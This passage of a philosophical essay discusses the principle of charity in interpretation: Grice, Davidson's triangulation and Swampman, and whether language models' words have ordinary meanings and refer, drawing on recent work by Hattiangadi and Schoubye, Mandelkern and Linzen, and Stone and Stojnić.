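The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that such experiments could not show that people are irrational. On his view, our standards of good reasoning rest on people's intuitions about which inferences are good. Normal people must therefore have an underlying ability that matches the standards, and their mistakes are lapses, like the ungrammatical sentences of a fluent speaker. Thagard and Nisbett replied that statistical reasoning is unlike grammar. University students differ widely in how well they do it, and they improve with training. The standards have improved too, whereas nobody would say that English grammar is better than it was 400 years ago.

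This is a good reply about statistics, where hardly anyone's untrained intuitions match the standards. It is weaker for simple deduction, because Thagard and Nisbett themselves accepted that almost everyone can infer "q" from "p" and "if p, then q". Rysiew (2008), in *Rationality Disputes*, reviews the continuing dispute among philosophers and psychologists, which some of them call the Rationality Wars. The evidence suggests that an interpreter's assumption of validity should be strong for short deductive arguments and weak for arguments about chances and samples.

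Thagard and Nisbett also objected to stronger forms of charity on practical grounds. A teacher who always interprets her students as having reasoned correctly will never teach them to reason better.

### Expecting a point

Quine's linguist finds obvious remarks the easiest to translate, because she can match them with the scene in front of her. *A New Approach to Charity* quotes Quine's line that "banal messages are the breath of life" for translation. Listeners who already know the language expect speakers to say something less obvious. If a friend at the dinner table says, "You have two hands," we wonder what he means, and may take it as a request to help clear the plates.

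Paul Grice gave the best-known account of this expectation in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He proposed that people in conversation follow a Cooperative Principle: each contributes what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He set out more specific maxims under four headings. Quantity covers giving enough information and not too much, and Quality covers trying to say what is true and what one has evidence for. Relation has the single maxim "Be relevant". Manner covers being clear, brief and orderly, which is why "They got married and had a child" suggests a different order of events from "They had a child and got married".

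Listeners can learn a lot when a speaker seems to break a maxim. In Grice's example, a philosophy teacher writes a reference for a student and says only that the student's English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly. The teacher knows the student well and knows that the reader wants to hear about the student's philosophy, so he could have said more. He also wanted to cooperate to some extent, since otherwise he would not have written at all. Without reinterpreting any of the words in the letter, the reader concludes that the teacher is conveying something he would rather not write down, which is that the student is no good at philosophy. Grice called this kind of conclusion an implicature.

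Labinaz, who complained that Quine left the required degree of rationality unclear, proposes replacing charity with Grice's Cooperative Principle. Under this principle, we expect only that a speaker is pursuing a common purpose with us, and if he doesn't seem to be, we can still look for his reasons. This works well for the teacher's letter, but the reader of that letter already knew English. An interpreter who doesn't yet know what any of the words mean cannot tell whether a remark is relevant, so she would still need Quine's or Davidson's kind of charity to begin.

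Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson tried to explain all of Grice's maxims by relevance alone. In their relevance theory, a remark is more relevant the more it changes what the listener believes, and less relevant the more effort she needs to understand it. Someone who speaks to us implies that his remark is worth the effort, so we start with the most accessible interpretation and stop when we find one that makes the remark worth it. Suppose we offer a guest coffee and he says, "Coffee would keep me awake." He is declining if he has just been yawning and asking for his coat, but accepting if he has to drive all night.

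This account also raises doubt about whether much everyday interpretation is charity. Fabio Paglieri argues that listeners fill in missing premises to save themselves effort, not out of generosity towards the speaker. Stevens agrees, and reserves the word "charity" for cases where an interpreter has to resist the first reading that occurs to her.

The expectation that people speak for a reason is much older than Grice. The tractate Arakhin of the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law completed in about 200 CE, discusses vows to donate the value of a person or thing. Someone might vow to give "the value of my leg", although the law sets no value on a leg alone. Rabbi Meir held that a person does not say something for no reason, so we must interpret the vow as a donation of some value. He presumed only that the speaker meant to give something. Talmudology's *Arachin 5a ~ Rabbi Meir on Maximizing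 Meaning* credits him with introducing the principle of charity. His rule is closer to Grice's principle than to Wilson's, because a vow is neither true nor false and contains no argument to repair.

### One argument, several readings

Suppose someone says, "Birds fly; penguins are birds; so penguins fly." He has not said whether he means all birds. If he does, his argument is valid, but its first premise is false. If he means that birds generally fly, which is what English speakers normally mean by "Birds fly," both premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow, because penguins may be exceptions.

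The speaker need not have been foolish to conclude that penguins fly. Someone who knew only that penguins are birds would have good reason to expect them to fly, until he learned more about them. A listener who assumes that the speaker reasons sensibly, but not necessarily validly, can therefore take his words in their ordinary sense and attribute the mistake to ignorance of penguins.

She could also make his conclusion true by stretching "fly" to cover moving by wingbeats through air or water, since penguins swim by beating their wings. All three sentences are then true if "birds" still means birds in general. But the argument is still invalid, and she cannot fix it by going back to "all birds", because ostriches do not move by wingbeats.

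If she ignores ordinary use completely, she can have both truth and validity by taking "fly" to mean "have feathers". The argument then becomes that all birds have feathers and penguins are birds, so penguins have feathers.

| Reading | Ordinary use | All three sentences true | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All birds fly | Strained | No | Yes |
| Birds generally fly | Yes | No, only the premises | No |
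| Birds generally fly or swim with their wings | No | Yes | No |
| All birds have feathers | No | Yes | Yes |

Nobody would choose the reading in the bottom row, although it does best on truth and validity together. Without some limit on what words can mean, an interpreter can turn any argument into a valid one with true premises, so the interpreter cannot simply give the four assumptions equal weight. Mrs Malaprop's listeners had a reason to depart from ordinary use, because her words sounded like the ones she wanted. In the penguin argument, the only reason to read "fly" as "have feathers" is that it would make the speaker right.

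The assumption of interest leads to a different kind of reading. If the speaker is watching a penguin waddle around at the zoo, he is probably joking. If he is teaching logic, he is probably showing his students what happens when they treat a generalisation as a rule without exceptions. In both cases he uses his words in the ordinary way but does not assert the conclusion. The lesson depends on the argument being bad, so a listener who charitably repaired it would miss the point.

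### Purpose or evidence?

Interpreters often choose a reading to suit the purpose of the exchange. A committee that wants the best decision may improve a member's argument without worrying much whether he had thought of the improvement himself. A teacher marking an exam should not do this, because she would be giving the student marks for her own reasoning.

Judges disagree openly about how much a law's purpose should count. Lander University contrasts Antonin Scalia, who held that judges must follow the text of a law, with David Souter, who defended an uncommon sense of "revoke" in *Johnson v. United States* (2000). Revoking a released prisoner's supervision would ordinarily mean ending it. Souter read "revoke" as "call back", which allowed a court to return the prisoner to prison and impose further supervision afterwards. He argued that the ordinary meaning fitted neither the rest of the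 law nor Congress's aim. Courts have to apply a law even when nobody can say exactly what its many authors had in mind, so they have a special reason to let its purpose settle what its words mean.

With a single speaker, an interpreter who chooses between conflicting assumptions according to her own purpose may end up answering a different question from the one she started with. LSE's *How Should We Interpret Dead Philosophers?* criticizes historians of philosophy for this, saying that they use charity to find the best ideas a text could express and then present these as what its author meant. Either aim is reasonable, but the quality of an idea is not evidence that a particular person had it.

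Hegel is a useful test because he seemed to contradict himself on purpose. He wrote that a moving thing is, "at one and the same moment", both here and not here. According to Lander University, readers normally make him consistent by taking his remarks about contradiction to describe how a thing develops into something else over time. That reading may suit other passages, but it is hard to reconcile with a sentence about a single moment. Thagard and Nisbett conclude that Hegel used "and" and "not" in the familiar way and meant to reject the law against contradiction. The context supports them. Hegel was discussing Zeno's paradoxes of motion and thought they showed that motion really is contradictory, so a translator who made him consistent would have hidden his view.

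Stevens distinguishes two questions an interpreter might ask when looking for the strongest version of an argument. In egocentric charity, the interpreter asks which version gives a strong reason from her own point of view. In emic charity, a term Stevens borrows from anthropology, the interpreter asks how the argument gives a strong reason from the arguer's point of view. Suppose a child who has seen only pigeons and sparrows says that penguins fly because they are birds. An egocentric interpreter might say, "You mean that they swim," and credit him with a thought he never had. An emic interpreter would see that he believes all birds fly and that he had good grounds for believing it.

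Stevens thinks that emic charity is not enough, because we can understand why someone believes something without considering whether he might be right. She recommends first working out the child's reason and then asking what we can learn from it. Most birds do fly, so his reason was good but limited. This order seems right. We should use evidence about the speaker to work out what he meant, and can then decide what to do with it based on the purpose of the exchange.

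The four assumptions matter most when we lack that evidence. If we found the penguin argument on a scrap of paper, with no clue to who wrote it or why, we could still tell what its sentences mean in English and that penguins do not fly, but not whether the writer was mistaken, joking or teaching logic.

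## Davidson on machines: whether interpretation needs a shared world

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by conversing with it in writing. Davidson objected in *Turing's Test* (1990) that an interrogator who sees only typed answers cannot find out whether the machine means anything by them, because she cannot see what in the world it is responding to.

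### What typed answers leave out

*Dil, Düşünce ve Turing* (Akoğlan, 2024) describes the three-person game on which Turing based his test. A man and a woman in separate rooms answer an interrogator's written questions, and each tries to convince the interrogator that he or she is the woman. Turing replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would do any worse. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

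Interrogators can be very charitable. In 1991, at the first Loebner Prize, a contest based on Turing's test, a program called PC Therapist convinced five of the ten judges that it was human. Akoğlan attributes this to the whimsical manner that its programmer, Joseph Weintraub, had given it, which made its incoherent conversation seem playful. The judges expected a speaker to have a point, so they read one into its replies.

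Davidson thought that what other people can observe settles what a speaker means, so he had no objection to judging a machine from the outside. But he thought Turing let the interrogator observe too little. Typed answers can show that a machine has the syntax of English, meaning that it combines English words correctly, but not that it has a semantics, meaning that its words refer to things and its sentences have truth conditions. If the machine types "It is raining", the interrogator understands the sentence because she knows English, but she cannot tell whether rain makes any difference to what the machine types. Davidson's interpreter, by contrast, learned what Kurt meant by "Es regnet" by observing that he accepted it in wet weather and not in dry.

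The interrogator cannot see what prompts a human correspondent's answers either, but if she knows he is human, she can assume he learned the word "rain" among people who used it when it rained. Davidson held that having a semantics requires such a history of dealing with objects and with other people. An adequate test would therefore let the interrogator watch the machine in its surroundings, and would also take its past into account.

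### Which cause is a thought about?

Davidson thought that the simplest beliefs are about whatever regularly causes them. If so, something must single out the relevant cause. When someone sees a cow and says "cow", the regular causes also include the light the cow reflects and whatever brought cows into existence. Davidson concluded that nothing about a solitary creature's responses could make them responses to the cow rather than to events at the creature's own eyes.

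Triangulation adds a second creature. Suppose a child and his mother both look at a cow. The light that reaches the child is not the light that reaches his mother, but if we trace the causes of their responses back, the two lines meet at the cow. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, sets out the argument in steps, which in shortened form are:

1. The observable facts about how a creature interacts with its surroundings must determine what it is thinking about.
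2. To do so, they must single out one common cause of its similar responses.
3. If we consider one creature alone, many causes fit equally well, and there are many ways to count its responses as similar.
4. If two creatures respond to each other and to the same thing, the cause they share stands out.
5. Their interaction is complex enough for thought only if we can interpret it as communication.
6. Therefore a creature can have thoughts only if it has communicated with another.

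Ludwig disputes the fourth step. Two people watching the news on an old television set exclaim at the same moment. The light from the screen caused both exclamations, but so did the electron beam behind the screen, the signal from the studio and the event the newsreader is reporting. Watching for longer does not single out one of these shared causes, because the same chain is there every evening.

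In practice, we say that the child is talking about the cow because we notice cows and assume that he does too. Davidson said much the same. But Ludwig points out that this assumption rests on our own psychology, and so goes beyond the observable facts that the first step allows. It is also an empirical assumption. We have good grounds for it with other humans, but a creature that tracked smells or magnetic fields might divide up its surroundings differently.

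### Where the idea of error comes from

Davidson also used triangulation to explain how a creature could understand that it might be wrong. He thought nobody can have beliefs without this understanding. A man who is surprised to find no coin in his pocket recognises that his earlier belief was false, and so distinguishes how things are from how he took them to be. Davidson compared a creature without language to a man bolted to the earth, who cannot look at a distant object from two positions and so cannot make sense of the question of how far away it is. A second speaker provides a second position from which to view the same world.

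Davidson offered this comparison in *Rational Animals* (1982) in place of a proof. Ludwig replies that one person can occupy both positions at different times. A walker sees a man on a hillside, but two minutes later, from closer, sees only a small withered tree. He knows that men do not turn into trees, so he concludes that he was mistaken. We also recognise mistakes in animals that have no language, as in Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that barks up the wrong tree.

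In *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, Verheggen (2020) defends Davidson by combining his two arguments. She distinguishes two problems. The distance problem is whether a creature is responding to a cow or to events at the creature's own skin, and the aspect problem is which feature of the cow it is responding to. Animals without language can solve the distance problem by reacting to each other and to the same object. They cannot solve the aspect problem, because any two cows have endless properties in common, such as being animals, being large and having four legs.

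A speaker therefore has to decide for herself which things count as alike, and this requires a difference between things that are alike and things that only seem alike to her. Two speakers can draw this distinction because they can disagree about whether an animal is a cow and settle the question without relying on either one's word alone. If someone had been alone all her life, no one could have disagreed with her, so whatever seemed right to her would be right, and her words would have no standard of correctness.

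Verheggen thinks Ludwig was wrong to imagine a detached observer who compares the behaviour of one creature with that of two. Such an observer could not interpret the creatures in either case, because she would have to talk with them to discover which aspects of things they meant. Somebody must therefore actually have interpreted a speaker, not just been able to.

This is a good account of how we learn what another person means. If we ask "Is that a cow too?" about a brown horse and the speaker says no, we know that "cow" does not mean brown. The account gives weaker support to the claim that a solitary creature could have no idea of error. The walker on the hillside had evidence for correcting himself, because he had gone closer and found a tree. He still had to decide which of his two impressions to trust, but two speakers must make similar decisions, and they can agree and both be wrong.

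### Swampman and the robot from the sandstorm

Davidson took the requirement of a history furthest in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). He imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree near him in a swamp, destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, leaves the swamp, seems to greet Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation, and nobody notices any difference. But Davidson held that Swampman has no thoughts at all. In his view, Swampman cannot recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and cannot mean anything by "house", because he never learned the word.

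An interpreter who could only watch Swampman among the objects around him could make sense of what he says. He says "It is raining" when it rains and puts up his umbrella. Davidson denies that he means anything by it, because he has no past. This is hard to reconcile with Davidson's account of interpretation, in which the interpreter learned what Kurt meant from what he said in various circumstances, without asking about his childhood. Ludwig, discussing triangulation, similarly says that we find out which concepts a person has by looking at what he can do with them, not at how he acquired them. Davidson could reply that a fully informed interpreter would know Swampman's origin, but he would still have to explain why it should outweigh everything Swampman does.

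Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts part of Davidson's conclusion and rejects the rest. He imagines a robot, assembled by chance in a sandstorm, that answers every question exactly as a man called John would. He argues that when the robot says "Plato was wise", it is not talking about Plato, because nothing connects it with him. He supports this with a kind of thought experiment that Hilary Putnam made famous. Two exactly similar men each see a different stranger, and the strangers are also exactly similar. Each man thinks about the stranger he has seen, although nothing inside the men differs.

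It does not follow that the robot cannot think at all. A brain that has always been in a vat cannot think about Socrates, but Kuczynski argues that it can dream, do mathematics and have the concept of a leg, which requires only knowing what legs do for a creature. Seeing a particular cat chase a particular dog involves the general thought that some four-legged creature is chasing another, and he thinks the brain could have that general thought without a thought about those particular animals. He concludes that if Turing's machine does not think, the reason is not its lack of causal contact with the world.

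The argument is most convincing for mathematics, where it is hard to say what encountering objects would add. It is weaker for legs, because defining them as what holds up a body and carries it over the ground requires the concepts of a body and of ground. Davidson would ask how the brain acquired those concepts. On his view, the brain's thoughts would be about the states of the machine that feeds it signals. The fact that people dream of unicorns doesn't show that a brain could think about legs without ever encountering objects, because those people have spent their waking lives among animals.

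Kuczynski has a sandstorm create the robot because scientists building it in a laboratory would have known about Plato, and their knowledge might have given the robot a connection with him. The same possibility arises for a language model, because people who knew about Plato wrote its training text. Whether the model's names can inherit their reference from those people is a separate question from whether the model has itself interacted with the world.

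### The octopus on the telegraph line

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller started the recent debate about language models and the world in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Goldstein and Levinstein retell it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable, and an extremely intelligent octopus listens in. It has never seen a tree, but it learns how the two people use the word "tree" and can imitate one of them well. One person then invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would not understand what a catapult is or be able to work out how it behaves, and that a model trained only on text was in the same position.

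Bender and Koller's reasoning resembles Davidson's, but they claimed that a sufficiently sensitive test would expose a system that had learned only from text. If such a system answered every question about catapults correctly, that would count against their claim but not against Davidson's, because he denied that typed answers could settle the matter, however good they were.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a causal chain does connect a language model to the world, since cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing affects the model's internal states. A sign also doesn't always have to be an effect of what it represents. For example, a low barometer reading represents a storm, but a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

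They also suggest that a capable enough reader could form hypotheses about what produced a text. Scientists do something similar when they infer that particles nobody can see exist. An octopus that read enough about machine learning might conclude that there were researchers and computers somewhere.

Goldstein and Levinstein admit that there is little direct evidence that language models form explicit hypotheses, but some experiments show models reconstructing the situation behind a sequence of symbols. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or describing the board. They trained a second program, called a probe, to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. The model also played well after an opening move that the researchers had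 left out of its training.

This is a strong reply to Bender and Koller, because the model was given only lists of moves and never a board, but it is a weaker reply to Davidson. The lists might look the same whether people had played the games on wooden boards or a computer had generated them, so the structure inside the model could correspond equally well to either. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone may not determine what a state refers to, because different sets of things can share one structure. Davidson would also ask where a reader's first concepts come from. Scientists who infer unseen particles already have concepts they acquired among things they could see.

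### Does a model have a world of its own?

M. Beatrice Fazi argued in 2024 that a language model produces genuine language by combining what it has learned into a coherent whole. She thought this whole was "a world" of its own rather than ours, because the model has no senses. In her example, a model can connect the English word "sea" with the Italian "mare", but not with childhood memories of summers by the Mediterranean.

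Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, answers her with Davidson's argument against the idea that different peoples might live in different worlds of thought. If we could translate nothing a people said, we would have no reason to think they were speaking a language. If we could translate most of it, we could identify the remaining differences, but only because we and they were talking about many of the same things. Either way, we could not establish that a language was about a wholly separate world.

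Language models are very good at translation, and Denson adds that we can recognise their mistakes only because we take most of their text to be about familiar objects. He also questions the example of the sea, because a model trained on enough writing by people who grew up on the coast might associate "mare" with childhood summers as well as most speakers do. He concludes that the text is about the one world we share, even though we interpret it without supposing that the model believes it.

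If a model's text is language, that is a good reason to deny that it describes a private world. But Davidson objected to Turing that readable sentences do not show that a machine has a semantics. Denson relies on the fact that we read the text as language, and Turing's interrogator does that too. Denson also gives up the sentences a speaker holds true, which Davidson used as the evidence for interpretation.

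Koťátko (2025), in *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči*, discusses a different part of Davidson's theory, his later view that a remark means what the speaker intends it to mean and the listener takes it to mean. He describes how a language model could respond properly to Mrs Malaprop without having intentions or attributing any to her. In a conversation about a poem, the words "derangement" and "epitaphs" are very improbable. The system finds words that would be probable in their place, picks the pair most like the originals, and continues as if she had said "a nice arrangement of epithets". An anonymous reviewer told him that in such cases GPT-4.5 tended to go by the speaker's intended meaning, whereas DeepSeek R1 kept to the conventional one.

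Koťátko thinks that people also sometimes talk automatically, when one sentence prompts the next and nobody intends much more than to keep the conversation going. Intentions therefore cannot distinguish all human talk from a model's output. He predicts that if people go on questioning AI systems, objecting to their answers and weighing their replies, it will one day seem absurd to deny that the systems make assertions. Philosophers could not overrule this practice, because everyday practice determines what counts as an assertion.

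His procedure shows how much of Mrs Malaprop's meaning a listener can recover by comparing words with other words. Davidson could accept this and still point out that the system never looks at the poem. Similarly, even if people generally called the system's answers assertions, that would not tell us which things in the world the answers were about.

### What pictures, tools and correction add

It is useful to compare a model that receives only text with the child in the cow example. When a user types "My cat is asleep", she is responding to the cat, while the model is responding to her sentence. If we trace the causes of their responses back, the nearest thing they share is the sentence. Text plays the same role for the model that events at the skin played for Davidson's solitary creature. People correct such a model when they rate its answers in training, but they and the model are not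 looking at a cat together.

Models that also accept images share more with their users. In Goldstein and Levinstein's account, systems such as Google's Gemini process pictures and words in one mathematical space, where a picture of a cat and the word "cat" can be linked. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a boat and the model calls it a yawl. The user can reply that it is a ketch and point out where the rear mast stands. She can also test what the model is responding to by changing the photograph. If it said "yawl" whenever a certain harbour was in the background, she would discover that it was not responding to the masts. Working out which feature the model is responding to is the aspect problem, and she would be solving it by talking to the model, as Verheggen recommends.

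The distance problem is harder to solve. The user and the model share a photograph of a boat, but the boat itself is an earlier cause in the same chain, just as an event is an earlier cause of the television news about it. A person who sees the photograph can usually draw on past experience of boats, whereas the model can draw only on other photographs and what people wrote about them.

Systems that act can encounter some things directly. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Google's PaLM-E, which connects a language model to a robot that can find a bag of potato chips among other objects and pick it up. They mention Gemini Robotics as a newer system of the same kind. This is close to the test Davidson wanted, because an interpreter can move the bag, watch the arm and say "No, the other one." By 2026, coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs with little supervision,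 were also carrying out long tasks. An agent changes a file, runs a test and, if the test fails, tries something else. Whether the test fails does not depend on what anyone says, so the agent, like the walker on the hillside, can discover that it was wrong.

| What Davidson asked for | Text only | Text and images | Tools and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interpreter can see what the system responds to | Only text | Text and pictures | Also files, test results or objects within reach |
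| Both respond to the same thing | The same sentences | The same pictures | The same files or objects |
| Something besides a speaker's word can reveal an error | Only other text | The picture | A failed test or the wrong bag |
| A history of dealing with things and people | Other people's writing, and ratings of its answers | Other people's pictures as well | Its own dealings, though often brief |

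Present systems are weakest in the last row. Goldstein and Levinstein note that a model's weights do not change while people use it, and that current agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Some chatbots, however, save notes about a user for later conversations. Within a session, a model can also learn from examples and respond to corrections. An agent that has spent hours changing files and running tests therefore has a short history with those files and with the person who corrected it.

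Davidson never specified how long a system's history must be. If its purpose is to establish what the system is responding to when it uses a word, a few hours could be enough for "file" and "test", while the system's use of "rain" would still depend entirely on what people had written. Davidson would probably have resisted crediting a system with meaning one word at a time, because he thought that any belief needs many others. But children also begin with a few words for the things in front of them, and on his own account they must somehow get from those words to a language.

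## Whether a language model's words have their ordinary meanings

Suppose a user asks Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, for the capital of Spain, and it produces the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain." She takes the words in their ordinary English sense and learns something true. Davidson would have asked whether Claude had ever interacted with the world that she and Madrid belong to. But she only needs to assume that the sentence means what it would mean in an atlas, not that Claude means anything by it.

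Something has to make that assumption correct, because marks that look like English are not always English. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to form the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same words in a text message. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this, while the ants have said nothing about anybody. Whether a chatbot's sentence is more like Luke's message or the ants' tracks depends on what the ants lack.

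### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that what matters is intention, and that language models have no more of it than ants do. Their argument has three premises:

1. Many sentences can say different things on different occasions, and the speaker's intention decides which.
2. Every expression needs a speaker's intentions and beliefs, because any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages.
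3. Language models have no intentions or beliefs of the required kind.

If all three are true, a model's outputs mean nothing.

The first premise rests on cases. In one, Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention outweighed the reading her listeners found most natural, and a rule that favors the interpretation with the most truths would have given "bat" the wrong meaning.

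Pronouns and words like "tall" raise the same issue. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," we normally take Maya to be wearing the glasses. If we know that Sita sees badly without hers, we may take Sita to be wearing them. If Malik is five years old and measures 130 centimetres, "Malik is quite tall" is true when the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false when she is comparing him with people in general. If nobody intended either comparison, on this view the sentence makes no definite claim.

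The sentence "There is something in the boot" illustrates the second premise. A Canadian would be talking about footwear, whereas a British speaker might be talking about a car. The speaker has to attach her words to one set of conventions, although she cannot make them mean whatever she chooses. She can do this without thinking about it. Sita has two concepts, one for each kind of bat, and her intention consists in the fact that a thought containing one of them led her to speak. The third premise is therefore a claim about what happens inside a model, and evidence can support or undermine it.

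Hattiangadi and Schoubye use what they call ersatz meaning to explain how people learn things from chatbots. A reader pretends that a competent English speaker produced the text. If she asks whether any mammals can fly and gets the answer "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly," she takes "bat" to mean the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and false. They recommend that she choose the reading she can expect to learn most from. She is applying a principle of charity to text that has no speaker. She presumes truth and relevance, as she would with a friend, but she cannot misunderstand what the model meant, because on this view it meant nothing.

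### What a model does with the word "bat"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support their third premise by arguing that a model cannot distinguish the two kinds of bat. A model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and they say that "bat" receives the same vector whether the text is about mammals or cricket.

A model looks up the same initial vector each time a token occurs, but its successive layers then revise the vector in light of the surrounding tokens. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, use the word "racket" to explain how models learn to do this. Early in training, the revised vectors for different occurrences of the word differ only randomly. The model predicts text better if some of these vectors make words such as "tennis" and "serve" more likely and others make "din" and "banging" more likely, so training gradually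 pushes the two groups apart. They cite studies from 2019 and 2021 of BERT, an early language model from Google, as evidence that models distinguish fine differences in word meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that tokens are often fragments of words, so a model loses track of which units have meaning. But people face a similar problem when they listen. "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it" can sound the same, so a listener has to work out where one word ends and the next begins. A model likewise has to recover words from fragments, and its fluency suggests that it usually succeeds.

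Another of their arguments concerns chance. A chatbot usually picks each token partly at random from the probable ones, so it can contradict itself when asked the same question again. Sita might also word an answer in several ways, but all of them would express the same belief. The chatbot's contradictions are some evidence that it has no settled belief behind its answers. They are much weaker evidence that the answers are meaningless, because a student who guesses "Peano" on Monday and "Gödel" on Tuesday has named two real people.

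Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument, which does not depend on how many vectors a word gets. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its members produced texts with the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights. Its two groups of vectors for "bat" would be just as distinct, but neither would have anything to do with animals or cricket. The inside of a model can therefore show which use of "bat" the model is continuing, but something outside the model has to determine what each use is about.

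### Peano and the history of a name

Mandelkern and Linzen look to the history of words for what makes them refer. They suppose that Luke had never heard of Peano until he read an article consisting of the single sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". His only substantial belief about Peano is therefore false of Peano and true of Gödel. As in Kripke's Gödel case, Wilson's rule gives the wrong result. Under that rule, Luke would be talking about Gödel and would be right about who proved the theorem, when he is clearly wrong.

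On their account, Luke's word refers to Peano because Luke picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. This is a form of semantic externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the user's head. Hilary Putnam supported it with the example of someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech. If he points at an elm and says "This is a beech," he is wrong, so his word "beech" must refer to beeches. The speaker relies on the word's history and on other people's expertise to settle what it refers to.

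Suppose a language model's training text includes the article Luke read, and the model produces the sentence about Peano. A sceptic will say that the model received only the forms of words, and that forms do not determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that those forms have histories of use. Luke did not know the history of "Peano" either, and had a false idea of where it led, but he still referred to Peano when he used the name.

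They do not claim to have proved that a model's words refer. That depends on whether the model belongs to the community in the relevant way, and they treat its ordinary-looking conversation as evidence that it does. One might require members to draw the usual inferences, for example from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". Models would meet that requirement, since they are good at learning connections between words.

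Intention is a more serious obstacle, because Kripke, one of externalism's founders, required that someone who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person he got it from. A man who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark is not using it to talk about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think that the required intention must be very slight, perhaps no more than going along with the community, and see no clear argument that models lack it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that going along with the community would settle at most which language is in use, not which bat Sita had in mind. They also argue that Luke had to acquire a concept of Peano to defer to others about him, and they think a model cannot acquire such a concept.

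Kripke required speakers to intend to use a name as the people they learned it from did. Steffen Koch suggested in 2025 that a model does not need this intention, because its design serves the same purpose. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* quotes his argument that developers build models to apply words as the training texts apply them. This is a plausible substitute, because Kripke's requirement served to exclude people who give an old name a new use, and training on existing text penalises a model for doing that.

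*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's argument because training treats texts only as data about sequences of words. The essay compares this to counting the occurrences of "and" in books of philosophy without caring what the books say. But a trained model, unlike a count, uses the words in new sentences, in the places where English speakers would use them. The essay also supports its objection with ChatGPT's descriptions of its own workings, which ChatGPT, when asked, attributed to published documents rather than introspection.

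Names with many bearers raise a different problem. Millions of people are called Muhammad. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a famous boxer might be the main source of the name in the training text. If the main source fixed the reference, a bank's chatbot that gave a customer called Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. Rhee (2026) similarly objects in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that an inherited history does not explain how a model selects among the things associated with a word. For example, a model can treat Paris in France and Paris in Texas differently.

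Two facts reduce this difficulty. First, the revised vectors can keep different uses of a name apart, as they do with "racket". Second, the text that a user or a bank supplies has its own history. Somebody entered the customer's name in the bank's records to refer to him, and the chatbot continues that use. When Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss "tall", they set aside cases in which a model takes its meaning from the user's prompt. This exception is large because nearly everything a chatbot produces is a response to somebody's words.

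### Convention without intention

Stone and Stojnić reject the demand for intentions even for human speakers. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but by a slip of the tongue says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She loses the point because her sentence is false. It is about rats, although she never intended to mention them.

Psychologists explain such slips by how people produce speech. A speaker's message activates an entry in her mental dictionary, and the activation spreads to related entries. Sometimes this process selects the wrong entry, and she says "tennis bat" instead of "tennis racket". Stone and Stojnić conclude that the selected entry determines which word she has used, whatever she intended, and that the conventions of the language give that word its meaning. An entry's history determines which word it belongs to. "Racket" in the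 sense of sports equipment goes back to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while "racket" in the sense of noise began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound.

On this account, a model produces English words because its training gives it something like dictionary entries, drawn from texts with the right history, and it selects among them. A wave that leaves the shape of "Spain" on a beach doesn't produce a word, because it doesn't select among entries. The model doesn't have to intend to follow the conventions of English, just as a chess program makes real moves without intending to follow the rules. The account also explains why Sita was wrong about the window, since her word came from the entry for the mammal.

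Stone and Stojnić extend this argument to pronouns. "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" has two readings. If Liz was reacting to what Phil did, she poked Phil, but if the sentence compares two things that happened to Stanley, she poked Stanley. They hold that, by a rule of English, the relation between the two halves determines whom "him" refers to. Their evidence includes the linguist Andrew Kehler's sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People find it odd, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her". A charitable listener should settle on Thatcher at once, since she is the only woman mentioned and the sentence would then make good sense. The fact that people don't do this suggests that a rule of grammar has already determined that "her" refers to Reagan.

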